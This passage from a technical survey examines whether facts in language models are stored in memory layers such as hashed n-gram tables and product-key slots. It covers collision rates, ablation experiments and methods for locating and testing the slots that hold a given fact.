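5. It compares the key with the current hidden state $h$ to compute a gate $\alpha$, and adds $\alpha W_V e$ to the hidden state.

The gate is

$$\alpha=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size, $d$ is the length of $h$, and sigmoid converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The original design also includes a short convolution, which mixes in the gated values from a few earlier tokens.

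If each word in "Where was Marie Curie born?" is one token, the model reads eight rows for "marie curie" and eight for "was marie curie" when it reaches "Curie". The first eight are the same wherever the name appears, but the other eight change with the preceding word. Editing everything the table adds at this name therefore requires accounting for "was marie curie", "of marie curie", "physicist marie curie" and so on.

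The gate only rescales the value, so if we ignore the convolution, a given n-gram row always contributes a vector in the same direction. This makes the row more like the plain vector used in 2019 than the gated slot of Berges and colleagues.

### What predictable addresses offer an inspector

Row numbers depend only on token IDs, so the system can compute them before the model runs. Cheng, Tian and colleagues used this to keep a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary computer memory and fetch rows in advance, which slowed the model by less than 3%.

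Without running the model, an inspector can use the same property to list every row the model will read for a document, or to search a large body of text for the phrases that lead to a particular row. With dense neurons or learned queries, both tasks would require running the model. The same calculation can help trace where a row's contents came from. The hash never changes during training, and a row receives a training signal only from text that leads to it, so an engineer with the training data could list the documents that might have shaped that row.

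The addresses are predictable, but they depend on wording. "The physicist who discovered polonium" shares no n-grams with "Marie Curie", so the table can't link the two phrases to the same person, and the rest of the model has to do it. A window of two or three tokens is also usually too short to contain both a name and the question about it, so a row seems more likely to hold information about a name or a set phrase than a complete fact such as Curie's birthplace.

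The address also doesn't determine how much a row contributes. In *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues examined a row that a DeepSeek model reads for "a good". The sum of its squared gates was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". This pair is extreme, but a typical row in the same layer still varied fourfold between its 10th and 90th percentiles on exam passages. An inspector can predict the address from the text but must run the model to get the gate.

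Engram improved reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in Engram tables instead of additional experts. With Engram, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but only from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities. They attribute the larger gain on reasoning to the early layers no longer having to work out the meaning of common phrases.

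In another experiment, they held total size and compute fixed and varied how the parameters that are inactive for any one token were split between experts and Engram's table. Putting 20% to 25% of them in the table gave the lowest loss. Even with about 60% in the table, the model did roughly as well as one with only experts. A developer who wants as much of the model as possible in an inspectable table could therefore go well beyond the best split before the model became worse than an ordinary mixture of experts, at least at the scales they tested (up to 10 billion parameters).

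### Hashed tables in released models

By September 2026, a large released model used Engram. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in two Engram modules. Each module uses n-grams of two, three and four tokens, with eight hash heads per length and about 16 million rows per head. The model therefore reads 24 rows from each module for each token, or 48 in total.

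DeepSeek dropped the convolution because its gains did not justify the added complexity. This also helps inspectors, because what a module adds at a token now comes only from the rows read at that token. The value matrix $W_V$ splits into one part per row, so an inspector can calculate each row's contribution exactly. (The model keeps four parallel copies of the hidden state, each with its own gate, but all four receive the same value.)

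*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters in its main network and 51 billion in n-gram tables that feed a single layer. The Qwen team found that larger n-gram tables kept lowering the loss, while benchmark accuracy levelled off. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, Qwen's model hashes the original token IDs without normalising them. "Marie Curie" and "marie curie" therefore read different rows, and an engineer would have to edit both. The model also keeps a convolution, which makes exact attribution harder than in DeepSeek's model.

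Chen, Li and colleagues set every row of the tables to zero and found that both models depend on them for factual answers. But a model trained with a table may not use it. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models trained with hashed 2-gram and 3-gram tables. After training, the average gate was at most 0.0141, and the memory's additions were below 0.85% of the size of the hidden state. The released versions leave out the tables, which reduced the larger model from 24.35 to 20.80 gigabytes.

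The Metis report suggests two reasons. The models' first two layers already combine neighbouring tokens through short convolutions, and the tables were small enough that many phrases shared rows. The first reason can't be a complete explanation, because Qwen's model also applies a short convolution before it reads its table. Table size looks more promising, since each Metis table had about 1.7 million rows, compared with 16 million in DeepSeek's model and 20 million in Qwen's. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have varied table size alone in the Metis design.

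The product-key results described so far come from research models, and it is unclear whether any model released for general use contains a product-key layer. Anyone inspecting a memory in a large released model today will probably be working with hashed phrases.

### When phrases share a row

A collision occurs when a hash sends several phrases to the same row. DeepSeek's model has 99,092 normalised token IDs, so there are $99{,}092^2\approx 9.8$ billion possible 2-grams. With 16 million rows per head, each row has to cover about 610 possible 2-grams on average. For 3-grams, the average is about 61 million per row.

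Most of those combinations never occur, so the chance that a phrase shares a row depends on how many distinct phrases appear in real text. If a hash spreads $n$ phrases at random over $m$ rows, a given phrase has a row to itself with probability of about $e^{-n/m}$. About the same fraction of rows stay empty, so counting empty rows gives an estimate of how many phrases share one. Chen, Li and colleagues ran 115 million tokens through the hash and found that half the rows of a 2-gram head went unread. By this estimate, the text contained about 11 million distinct 2-grams, and half of them shared a row with another.

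DeepSeek trained on 45 trillion tokens, nearly 400,000 times as much text, so phrases must have shared rows far more often during training. If that text contained 100 million distinct 2-grams, an illustrative figure, a phrase would share each of its rows with about six others on average and have a 0.2% chance of having any given row to itself. A row shared by several unrelated phrases has to combine them in one vector, and *TF-Engram* (2026) concludes that such a table cannot provide a clean signal for any one phrase.

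Using eight heads makes collisions more manageable because two phrases that collide in one head will almost certainly read different rows in the other seven. The combination of eight rows therefore identifies a phrase, even though a single row doesn't. If six other 2-grams share each row, changing all eight rows for "marie curie" would also change one of the eight rows for about 50 other 2-grams. An engineer can list the affected phrases in advance by hashing a large body of text, which isn't possible with a learned query.

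A rare name is also unlikely to share a row with a very common phrase. In the text that Chen, Li and colleagues used, half of all reads by a 2-gram head went to 0.33% of its rows. A rare phrase has about a 2.6% chance of sharing one of those rows in at least one of its eight heads. It will mostly share rows with other rare phrases, so an edit could damage knowledge that ordinary tests rarely cover.

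These estimates assume that the hash spreads phrases evenly across the table. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports unusually many 2-gram collisions when the table size is close to a whole multiple of the vocabulary size. Counting collisions in the actual table is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

Normalisation also makes some phrases share rows, whichever hash is used. "Polish" and "polish" become the same ID, so "was Polish" and "was polish" map to the same rows in every head. Only the gate and the later layers can distinguish the nationality from the verb.

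Developers have little reason to remove collisions to improve quality. Tao Lin tested this in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) by giving each of the 100,000 most frequent 2-grams and 3-grams its own row. With the same total number of parameters, the loss was 4.4799, compared with 4.4809 for ordinary hashing, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Speed fell by about 11%. The model was small and trained on only 82 million tokens, but the result suggests that developers could give common phrases exclusive rows to make the memory easier to inspect, and that this would slow the model somewhat without reducing its quality.

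Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Grafting*, went further and improved quality with exclusive rows, each belonging to one phrase. They stored a million frequent n-grams of each length from two to four and matched them exactly. Rarer phrases, which had no match, still used ordinary hashed Engram rows. Average benchmark accuracy was 53.86%, compared with 52.43% for ordinary Engram. Each exclusive row contains a frozen hidden state from another, already trained model, so an inspector would know which phrase the row serves but would still have to interpret the vector.

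*Lngram* (2026) avoids address collisions by computing short codes from the hidden state and giving every sequence of codes its own row. But this removes the main advantage of hashing for an inspector, which is that the text alone determines the address.

### Matching the store to the task

Hashed rows are useful for knowing in advance which texts can reach an entry, for example when screening training documents or listing the side effects of an edit. Learned queries are probably better for finding one entry that serves many wordings of a question, because the hidden state can reflect meaning as well as spelling. Tiny experts have the same flexibility and add a control over each entry, but require a slightly longer log.

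Editing a hashed row can change the gate as well as the value, because the same row supplies both the key that sets the gate and the value that the gate scales. In DeepSeek's model, Chen, Li and colleagues found that ten directions account for about 98% or more of the gate's sensitivity to a row, while the value draws on nearly all 256. An engineer could probably rewrite most of a row's content without changing the gate much.

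| | Plain value vector | Tiny expert (PEER) | Hashed n-gram row (Engram) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the address | A trained query based on the hidden state | A trained query based on the hidden state | A fixed hash of the last few tokens |
| Can one predict it from text alone? | No, one must run the model up to that layer | No, one must run the model up to that layer | Yes |
| What a read adds | The value times a positive weight | The output vector times a weight and $\sigma(u_i^{\top}x)$, which can be zero | The row's projected value times a gate between 0 and 1 |
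| What entries share | Half-keys, with every slot in the same row or column | Half-keys, with every expert in the same row or column | The key and value matrices; colliding phrases also share the row itself |
| What an engineer can edit separately | The value | The input vector $u_i$ and the output vector $v_i$ | The row's contents, for all its phrases at once |

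## Checking that the facts are in the memory

An engineer can inspect or edit facts in a memory only if the model stores them there. No architecture guarantees this, because the model's other parameters could hold the same facts. Researchers have trained models with and without a memory to see how much the extra slots improve recall. They have also switched off the memory in trained models to see how much the models depend on it. The two tests can produce very different results for the same memory.

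### How much a memory improves recall

Berges and colleagues trained several versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each. One was dense throughout, and another had its middle dense layer replaced with a memory of about a million slots. Their improved design, Memory+, has three memory layers that share one gated pool. For comparison, they trained a mixture-of-experts model and a PEER model with roughly as many total parameters and nearly the same compute per token.

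The table shows their scores on NaturalQuestions (real search queries), TriviaQA, and PIQA (a two-choice test of common sense about physical objects). TriviaQA answers get partial credit for words that overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3B | 7.76 | 32.64 | 72.74 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5B | 8.14 | 31.46 | 73.72 |
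| One memory layer | 3.4B | 9.83 | 39.47 | 72.29 |
| PEER | 3.6B | 12.33 | 42.46 | 73.34 |
| Memory+, 1 million slots | 3.4B | 13.68 | 42.89 | 75.35 |
| Memory+, 4 million slots | 9.8B | 14.43 | 51.18 | 75.03 |
| Memory+, 16 million slots | 35.6B | 20.14 | 58.67 | 76.39 |
| Memory+, 64 million slots | 138.7B | 20.78 | 62.14 | 77.31 |
| Llama 2 7B (dense, 2 trillion tokens) | 7B | 25.10 | 64.00 | 78.40 |

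With 64 million slots, the memory model scored nearly twice as high as the dense model on TriviaQA, while its PIQA score rose by less than five points. The extra slots therefore seem to help mostly with recall, although the last quadrupling of the memory added only 0.64 points on NaturalQuestions.

Berges and colleagues also compared a dense 8-billion-parameter model with a Memory+ version that had 16 million slots, or 64 billion extra parameters. After training on a trillion tokens, the Memory+ model scored higher on TriviaQA (68.15 against 63.62) and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (63.04 against 59.68). On programming tests, it scored lower on MBPP (42.20 against 44.20) but higher on HumanEval (31.71 against 29.88). The MMLU gap had been much larger after 200 billion tokens, at 8.79 points, and Berges and colleagues suggest that memory helps models learn facts faster.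 The NaturalQuestions results don't fit this explanation very well, since the gap there grew from 0.75 to 1.82 points over the same period.

The comparison with mixture of experts is less convincing than it looks. At the 1.3-billion size, the mixture-of-experts model had only four experts per layer, and it scored lower on TriviaQA than the dense model despite having nearly three times as many parameters. Berges and colleagues also selected tokens for each expert during training but an expert for each token during testing, which may have lowered its accuracy somewhat. Cheng, Tian and colleagues used 72 routed experts per layer, and their model scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, against 33.0% for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. So adding many sparsely used parameters can greatly improve recall even without a lookup table.

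More slots don't always help this much. *MIDUS* (2025) describes a model with inserted blocks that contain product-key memories. Increasing the number of slots from 66,000 to a million raised average accuracy on seven tests from 53.13% to 53.50%. The paper's hypothesis is that more slots mainly help with retrieving facts or patterns. But more than half of the gain came from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and the MMLU score rose by only 0.17 points.

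Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, report a result that points more specifically to stored facts. Their memory works on whole texts rather than single tokens. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into nested clusters of similar content and gave each cluster its own block of neurons. The model loads only the blocks that match the question. An ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time for the chemical elements that appear least often in the training text. Adding memory parameters equal to about a tenth of the model's size raised this to 83%. Atomic numbers are hard to work out by reasoning, so most of this improvement probably came from better storage of facts.

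Their explanation is that text on every subject updates the parameters that are always in use, which tends to overwrite rare facts, while only similar documents update a cluster's block. If the same is true of product-key slots, an engineer should expect to find obscure facts in the memory more often than famous ones. Curie's birthplace might be mentioned often enough for the dense layers to learn it anyway.

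### Better recall doesn't show where a fact is

Suppose a dense model gets Curie's birthplace wrong and a Memory+ model gets it right. The fact could be in the memory slots, or it could be in a dense layer that had room for it because other associations were stored in the memory instead. Comparing scores can't distinguish these cases, and Berges and colleagues describe their results as "only high level empirical evidence" that memory layers make models more factual.

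Most of the feed-forward layers in a Memory+ model are still dense, and, as described earlier, going from three memory layers to six cancelled the improvement in overall loss. Recall held up better, and the loss on TriviaQA answers with six memory layers, 7.73, was still lower than with one. Placement also mattered, since the loss was 7.64 with memory at layers 8, 12 and 16 but 7.20 with memory at layers 4, 12 and 20, although both models had the same number of slots and dense layers. A memory's contribution to recall therefore depends partly on the dense layers around it.

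Those layers can hold many facts on their own. Llama 2 7B has no memory layer, but it scored higher on both NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA than the 138.7-billion-parameter Memory+ model. Llama 2 was trained on twice as much text with about ten times the compute, so the comparison doesn't show which parameters store facts more efficiently. Still, a model doesn't necessarily keep its facts in the memory just because the memory is larger.

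Gains can also mislead readers about what a memory does. Engram improved reasoning more than factual recall, so someone judging by gains alone would conclude that its tables have more to do with reasoning than with facts.

### Switching off the table

Cheng, Tian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by suppressing the tables' output in a trained Engram model while it answered questions, leaving everything else unchanged. On factual tests, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original score, with TriviaQA at 29%. On reading comprehension tests, which supply a passage containing the relevant information, it kept 81% to 93%. They take this to confirm that the tables are the model's main store of factual knowledge.

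These percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because C3, the reading test on which the model kept 93% of its score, is multiple-choice. Guessing alone would keep roughly 40% of the score on C3, while it earns almost nothing on TriviaQA. Still, 93% is far enough above the guessing level that the contrast between the two kinds of task is clearly real.

Removing the tables lowers the Engram model's TriviaQA score by 71%, even though the model scored only 1.9 points higher than an equally large model without tables. The model without tables probably had to store many of the same facts in its experts. Comparing two trained models therefore measures only the advantage of one store over another. Switching off a store is more useful for finding where an existing model keeps its facts, because it measures how much that model relies on the store.

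Deleting a memory table can also confirm that the model hardly uses it, as the nearly closed gates in the Metis models suggested. *Think Twice* reports that deleting the 1.77-billion-parameter memory from the larger model changed its loss on pretraining text from 0.733898 to 0.733894 bits per byte. On 44,684 tokens of post-training text, the model's top prediction stayed the same 97.65% of the time, and the average loss fell very slightly. An average could hide the loss of a few rare facts, but this memory evidently wasn't the model's main store of anything. An audit of a table should probably start with this check, since it requires no retraining.

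### Missing facts or general damage?

A large drop is harder to interpret than no drop. The other layers learned to work with the table's output, so removing it gives them inputs unlike any they saw in training. The model could fail to answer a question even though the fact is intact. Cheng, Tian and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They concentrated on factual recall and reading comprehension, the two extremes, because they expected noisier results on tasks that mix several abilities.

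The reading scores rule out the simplest version of this objection, since a badly broken model would fail at reading as well. Recall also doesn't seem unusually fragile in general. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing single critical layers from dense Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B models cut performance in mathematics by 60–80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA from removing a single layer were only 10–30%.

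A narrower kind of damage, to the recognition of names, could still explain the Engram result. The model has to recognise a person's name to answer a question about them from memory, but it can often answer from a passage by matching words. The tables appear to help with recognition. Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of names and found that layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled roughly layer 12 of the model without tables. In the examples they plotted, the gates opened at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", although they chose to plot the gates that best fitted this pattern. With the tables off, the model might not recognise "Marie Curie" early enough to use facts about her stored in later layers. The tables would then provide access to facts stored elsewhere, as the Obama neuron did.

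The size of the drop gives some support to this explanation. If Cheng, Tian and colleagues ran the test on their 26.7-billion-parameter Engram model, its TriviaQA score would have fallen from 50.7% to about 15%. Their 4.1-billion-parameter dense model, trained on the same text, scored 33.0%. It would be surprising if the 21 billion parameters outside the Engram model's tables held fewer facts than the whole dense model. It seems more likely that some facts were still there but the model could no longer retrieve them.

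One way to test for general damage is to compare removing relevant rows with removing an equal number of irrelevant ones. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *EngramEdit* for facts they had written into the n-gram tables of LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Undoing the changes for one fact reduced recall of that fact sharply, almost as much as undoing every change. Undoing the same number of randomly chosen changes, to n-grams of the same lengths, had no effect. Each undone change restored the original row instead of leaving a gap, so the model still received the kind of input it was trained on. This is strong evidence that the model gets the new facts from the edited rows, but it doesn't show where the facts learned in pretraining are stored. Those facts have no earlier row to restore, so an engineer could instead substitute an average row for each row the model looks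 up for "Marie Curie" and, for comparison, do the same for other names that are about as common.

Researchers should also measure the effect on unrelated text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to erase memorised passages by switching off the parameters that contributed most to them. When these parameters were in the input embeddings, a lookup table with one row per token, predictions on control text got worse along with those on the memorised passages. Without the control text, it would have looked as if the researchers had found where the passages were stored. Other interventions in the study were much more precise, and some removed the memorisation by changing only 0.002% of the parameters, with modest effects on the control text. Most of these parameters were in attention layers, so it may be a mistake to look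 only at feed-forward layers and their replacements.

Another method restores a component instead of removing it. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies this method to mixture-of-experts models. The researchers corrupt the model's processing so that it loses its preference for the true answer over a false one, then put back one component's output from the uncorrupted run and check whether the preference returns. This avoids running the model with a part missing. But it wouldn't settle the question about Engram, because restoring the rows that identify Curie could bring back "Warsaw" whether or not those rows contain her birthplace.

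The cleanest control is to add a memory to a model that already works without one. In some experiments, Pouransari and colleagues froze a trained 160-million-parameter model and trained only the memory blocks. Removing the blocks restores the original model exactly, and its layers were never trained to rely on the memory. With about 240 million memory parameters loaded per question, the combined model averaged 44.5% on tests of specific knowledge, compared with 40.9% for an ordinary 410-million-parameter model.

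With this set-up, researchers can find the questions that the model answers correctly only when the memory is present. They should compare the answers one by one because, as *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) points out, a memory can supply missing associations but can also disrupt reasoning that was already sufficient. In an average score, these effects would partly cancel out. Even when an answer is correct only with the memory, the block might be helping the frozen model express a fact it already holds, though this is less of a concern for facts such as the atomic number of a rare element.

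### No such test on product-key layers

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on a product-key layer. For each of their "ablations", Berges and colleagues trained a new model with a different design. They didn't switch off the memory in a finished model and compare recall with reading. The evidence that product-key memories hold facts in their slots therefore consists mainly of gains in recall.

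The Engram result may not carry over to product-key layers. Engram adds its output alongside a block's usual layers, while a product-key layer in Berges and colleagues' design replaces a dense layer. Switching off the product-key layer would leave the block with no feed-forward processing, and in a Memory+ model this would happen in three blocks at once. This would probably cause more general damage, which makes a control more important.

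A reasonable test is to replace the output of the three memory layers with its average over ordinary text, then do the same to three dense layers in the same model. If averaging the memory layers hurt recall much more than reading, and averaging the dense layers didn't have this uneven effect, this would be good evidence that the model relies on its slots for factual recall in particular. Developers could also switch the memory off at random during training so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. But this might encourage the dense layers to keep their own copies of the facts, which would make the memory less useful for editing and removing them.

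## Locating the slots that carry a given fact

Even if a model keeps most of its facts in the memory, an engineer who wants to correct Marie Curie's birthplace has to find the right few slots among a million. Lin and colleagues used an access log to choose which slots to train on a new fact, and the same steps can produce a shortlist of slots for a fact already stored in the model. The log only records which slots the model reads, so the last step has to be an experiment that changes the shortlisted slots.

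### From a question to a shortlist

For Curie's birthplace, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Write several statements of the fact in different words and a question that asks for it. Check that the model answers the question correctly.
2. Run each text through the model and record which slots each head reads at each token, and with what weight.
3. Discard the reads at padding tokens, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long.
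4. Keep the slots that the model reads at least once in every statement and also in the question. Lin and colleagues call these the core set.
5. Rank the core set by TF-IDF score, which favours slots that the model reads often in these texts and rarely in general text.
6. Change the top-ranked slots and check whether the answer changes.

Lin and colleagues ranked all the slots that the model accessed for a batch of statements. They didn't use the question in the ranking because users' later questions aren't available during training. They computed core sets afterwards to check whether the ranking had picked sensible slots. Someone inspecting an existing fact has the question from the start and can use both filters.

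The wording of the statements affects the result. One of Lin and colleagues' examples is about Vienna, the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*. In the statement "The cat Vienna is a beloved part of Rising Damp", the name comes before the title, so the model doesn't have to recall the name from the title, as it does when answering the question. It might not read the slots it uses for that recall, and step 4 would then drop them. Statements that end with the answer are safer. In another example, the fact is that Walter Hagen was the first US-born winner of golf's British Open, but one of the statements only calls his win a historic moment for US golfers. The intersection might therefore drop a slot specific to his being the first.

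The model reads the slots at "Vienna" too late for them to have produced that word, so the question's log should stop at the token from which the model predicts the last piece of the answer.

### Ranking slots against general text

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". Search engines use it to find words that are common in one document and rare in others. Lin and colleagues apply it to slots:

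$$\mathrm{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_{j}c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_B(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads slot $i$ in the batch of interest. $B$ is a set of background batches, and $n_B(i)$ is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot $i$ at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 random batches of web text as the background.

Their fact-learning batches contained 64 sequences of 64 tokens. With four heads reading 32 slots each, that makes $64\times 64\times 4\times 32=524{,}288$ reads. (Their paper gives 1,024 reads per token at one point, but $32\times 4$ is 128.) Here are the scores of two hypothetical slots in such a batch:

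| | Reads in the batch | Share of all reads | Background batches with a read | Log factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot A | 2,000 | 0.0038 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.0004 |
| Slot B | 500 | 0.00095 | 4 of 1,000 | 5.30 | 0.005 |

The model reads slot A four times as often, but slot B scores about 13 times higher because the model hardly ever reads it on general text. A slot that appears in all 1,000 background batches scores zero, however often the model reads it in the batch of interest.

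Step 3 is necessary because padding can inflate a slot's score. In the same example, if each statement has 20 real tokens, the other 44 positions in its sequence are padding. A slot that one head reads at every padding position would collect $44\times 64=2{,}816$ reads across the 64 statements. If the background text contains no padding, the slot would score 0.037, about seven times as much as slot B. It would also enter the core set if the question had padding. Discarding padding lowers the total number of reads, which raises all the remaining scores by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

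The amount of background text limits how well the score can separate rare slots from very rare ones. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* describes a version with at most 200 background batches of one text each. A slot that appears in 0.4% of batches, like slot B, has a 45% chance of appearing in none of the 200, and would then look the same as a slot that general text never uses. A batch with more text touches more slots, so background counts from batches of different sizes are not comparable.

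TF-IDF also ignores how often the model reads a slot within each background batch. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, propose a score that takes this into account:

$$p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{p_B(i)}$$

In this formula, $p(i)$ is the slot's share of reads in the batch of interest and $p_B(i)$ is its share of reads in the background. (The full version adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the model reads slot A once in each of its 900 background batches and slot B once in each of its four, and each background batch also has 524,288 reads. Slot A then scores about 0.029 and slot B about 0.011, which reverses their TF-IDF order. Slot A looks specialised here, since 2,000 reads is far above its usual one per batch, but TF-IDF would give it a score near zero. An inspector should probably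 try both scores and test any slot that ranks high on either.

### Core sets of a few hundred slots

Lin and colleagues report that core sets typically contain 100 to 500 slots. For three facts they examined closely, they give the number of top-ranked slots they had to train before the model answered correctly.

| Fact | Slots in the core set | Trainable slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| The swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban over a drugs test | 477 | 25 |
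| The cat in *Rising Damp* was called Vienna | 169 | 25 |
| Walter Hagen was the first US-born winner of the British Open | 193 | 100 |

These core sets are far larger than chance would produce. A 20-token sentence reads at most 2,560 different slots. If slot selection were random, two such sentences would share about six, and three would almost never share any. The overlap must come from something the sentences share, but this could include grammar and common words as well as the fact. All the printed examples also end with the same end-of-text marker, which could add shared slots.

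Adding a statement can only shrink a core set or leave it unchanged, so the set's size depends partly on how many statements the researcher writes and how much they differ. A size such as 477 is therefore specific to the wordings used as well as to the fact. The core set sizes of two facts are comparable only if the researcher varied the wordings to a similar degree for both.

The number of trainable slots needed is also less precise than it looks. Lin and colleagues tried 25, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 trainable slots in their main comparison of settings. If they used the same steps here, the first two facts might have needed fewer than 25, the lowest number tested, and the Hagen fact needed more than 50 and at most 100.

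Lin and colleagues also marked where in each sentence the model read core slots and where it read the 100 slots with the highest TF-IDF scores. The two sets of reads generally fell at the same places, often at the boundaries of names. The researchers take this as a sign that TF-IDF finds the slots that matter for learning a fact. But the comparison was qualitative, and the model can read two different sets of slots at the same tokens. Counting how many of the 100 top-ranked slots are core slots would be more informative and would require only the existing logs.

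### Why shared reads are weak evidence

The main difficulty is that a core set exists whether or not the model knows the fact. An engineer could write several statements that the cat in *Rising Damp* was called Boris, add the question, and intersect the slots the model reads for each. This would produce another list of slots, probably with many of the same members, even though the model stores no fact about a cat called Boris. Lin and colleagues designed their analysis for learning. With the keys frozen, training on the statements can change the answer only if the model reads at least one trained slot when it answers the question. The core set contains the slots the model reads both for the question and for every statement. These are places where an engineer could write an answer, which may not be where pretraining put one.

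The same distinction applies to the 25 or 100 trainable slots. Training that many value vectors was enough to store a new answer. Nothing in pretraining limited older facts to so few slots, and some of those facts may not be in the memory at all.

Reads at name boundaries suggest that the model might instead use many core slots to recognise subjects such as *Rising Damp* or Marie Curie, in which case it would read them for any question about the same subject. TF-IDF can't remove such slots when its background is general web text, because Curie's name is rare there and a slot for Curie looks as specialised as a slot for her birthplace. A better background for locating facts would include other questions about Curie and questions about other people's birthplaces. Slots that remain prominent after both comparisons are more likely to concern the combination of person and birthplace. Lin and colleagues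 got more forgetting when they used their own training questions as the background, but they wanted to protect the model's general abilities rather than locate facts.

Counting reads also ignores their weights, so a slot that supplies half of a head's output counts the same as one that supplies a thousandth. The log already contains the weights, so an inspector can add those up instead. It would be even better to measure how much each slot's contribution raises the score of the answer "Warsaw". *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies this kind of measure to the experts in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers used short descriptions of what 30 experts do to write prompts, each with a target word that the described expert should promote. In most cases, that expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the word. On prompts written for other experts, it usually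 wasn't selected.

### A test that could settle it

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a comparison of memory research on brains and on language models, distinguishes signals that a memory requires, signals that can produce a memory effect, and signals that only accompany successful recall. An access log can only show that reading a slot accompanies recall. A researcher has to disable the core set to find out whether recall requires it.

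The control slots should be ones that the model reads for the same question but that fall outside the core set, with similar numbers of reads and similar total weight. An equal number of random slots is an almost worthless control for a memory layer because the model reads so few of them. If a researcher picks 477 slots at random from a million, the model will read about one of them on average when processing a 20-token question. Blanking slots that the model doesn't read has no effect, so almost any core set would look important by comparison.

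*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) adds a useful control. The researchers switch off random sets of experts of the same size, but they also switch off the experts they identified for one question while asking the model a different one. If this also spoils the answer, the experts probably serve that style of question in general. For Curie, a researcher could blank the core set for Ernest Rutherford's birthplace and ask where Curie was born. Any slots that the two core sets share may serve birthplace questions in general, so the researcher should also repeat the test without blanking them.

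A full test on a product-key layer would need these comparisons:

| Slots to blank | Question | Result if the core set carries Curie's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Curie's core set | Her birthplace, in wordings not used to find the set | Recall falls sharply |
| Matched slots outside the core set | Her birthplace | Recall falls much less |
| Core set for Rutherford's birthplace | Her birthplace | Recall falls much less |
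| Curie's core set | Other facts about Curie | Little change |
| Curie's core set | Unrelated facts and ordinary text | Little change |

If the model lost the facts about Curie's husband and her Nobel Prizes along with her birthplace, the core set would probably provide access to everything stored about her, as the Obama neuron did for Obama.

Counting correct answers may be too crude for this test. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) instead uses the answer margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Suppose blanking some slots lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises that of "Paris" from 0.1 to 0.2. The margin falls from 1.79 to 0.41, but the model still answers "Warsaw", so a count of correct answers would miss the change.

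A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is gone. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned new facts one after another. It could no longer correctly answer any test question about some of the earlier facts it had learned from repeated statements, yet statements of those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training.

Replacing a slot's content can reveal more than blanking it. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) swaps the content that a video model reads from memory while keeping the selected entries and the rest of the computation fixed. On a memory layer, a researcher could keep the slot numbers and weights for the Curie question but insert values from the core set for Albert Einstein's birthplace. If the answer changed from "Warsaw" to "Ulm", this would be strong evidence that the values determine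 the city, because damage alone couldn't explain why Ulm appeared. If the answer didn't change to "Ulm", the result would be harder to interpret, because the two core sets have no natural slot-by-slot pairing and the gate might treat the inserted values differently. According to the video study, testing a single wrong memory isn't enough, because a swap can change the broader context as well as the identity. A researcher should therefore also try values from less closely related slots, and average values that carry no particular content.

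In a model with several memory layers, changing slots in an early layer alters the hidden state, so later memory layers may read different slots from those in the original log. Logging the reads again after the intervention would show whether this happened.

### The nearest published result

Nobody appears to have run this test on the core set of a product-key layer. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, ran a similar test on a different kind of memory. Niu's models learned about 40,000 invented facts, each linking an entity and a relation to another entity. The main design passes the text through the same three transformer layers four times and reads a shared memory after each of the first three passes. For each read, a router selects two of the memory's 128 experts.

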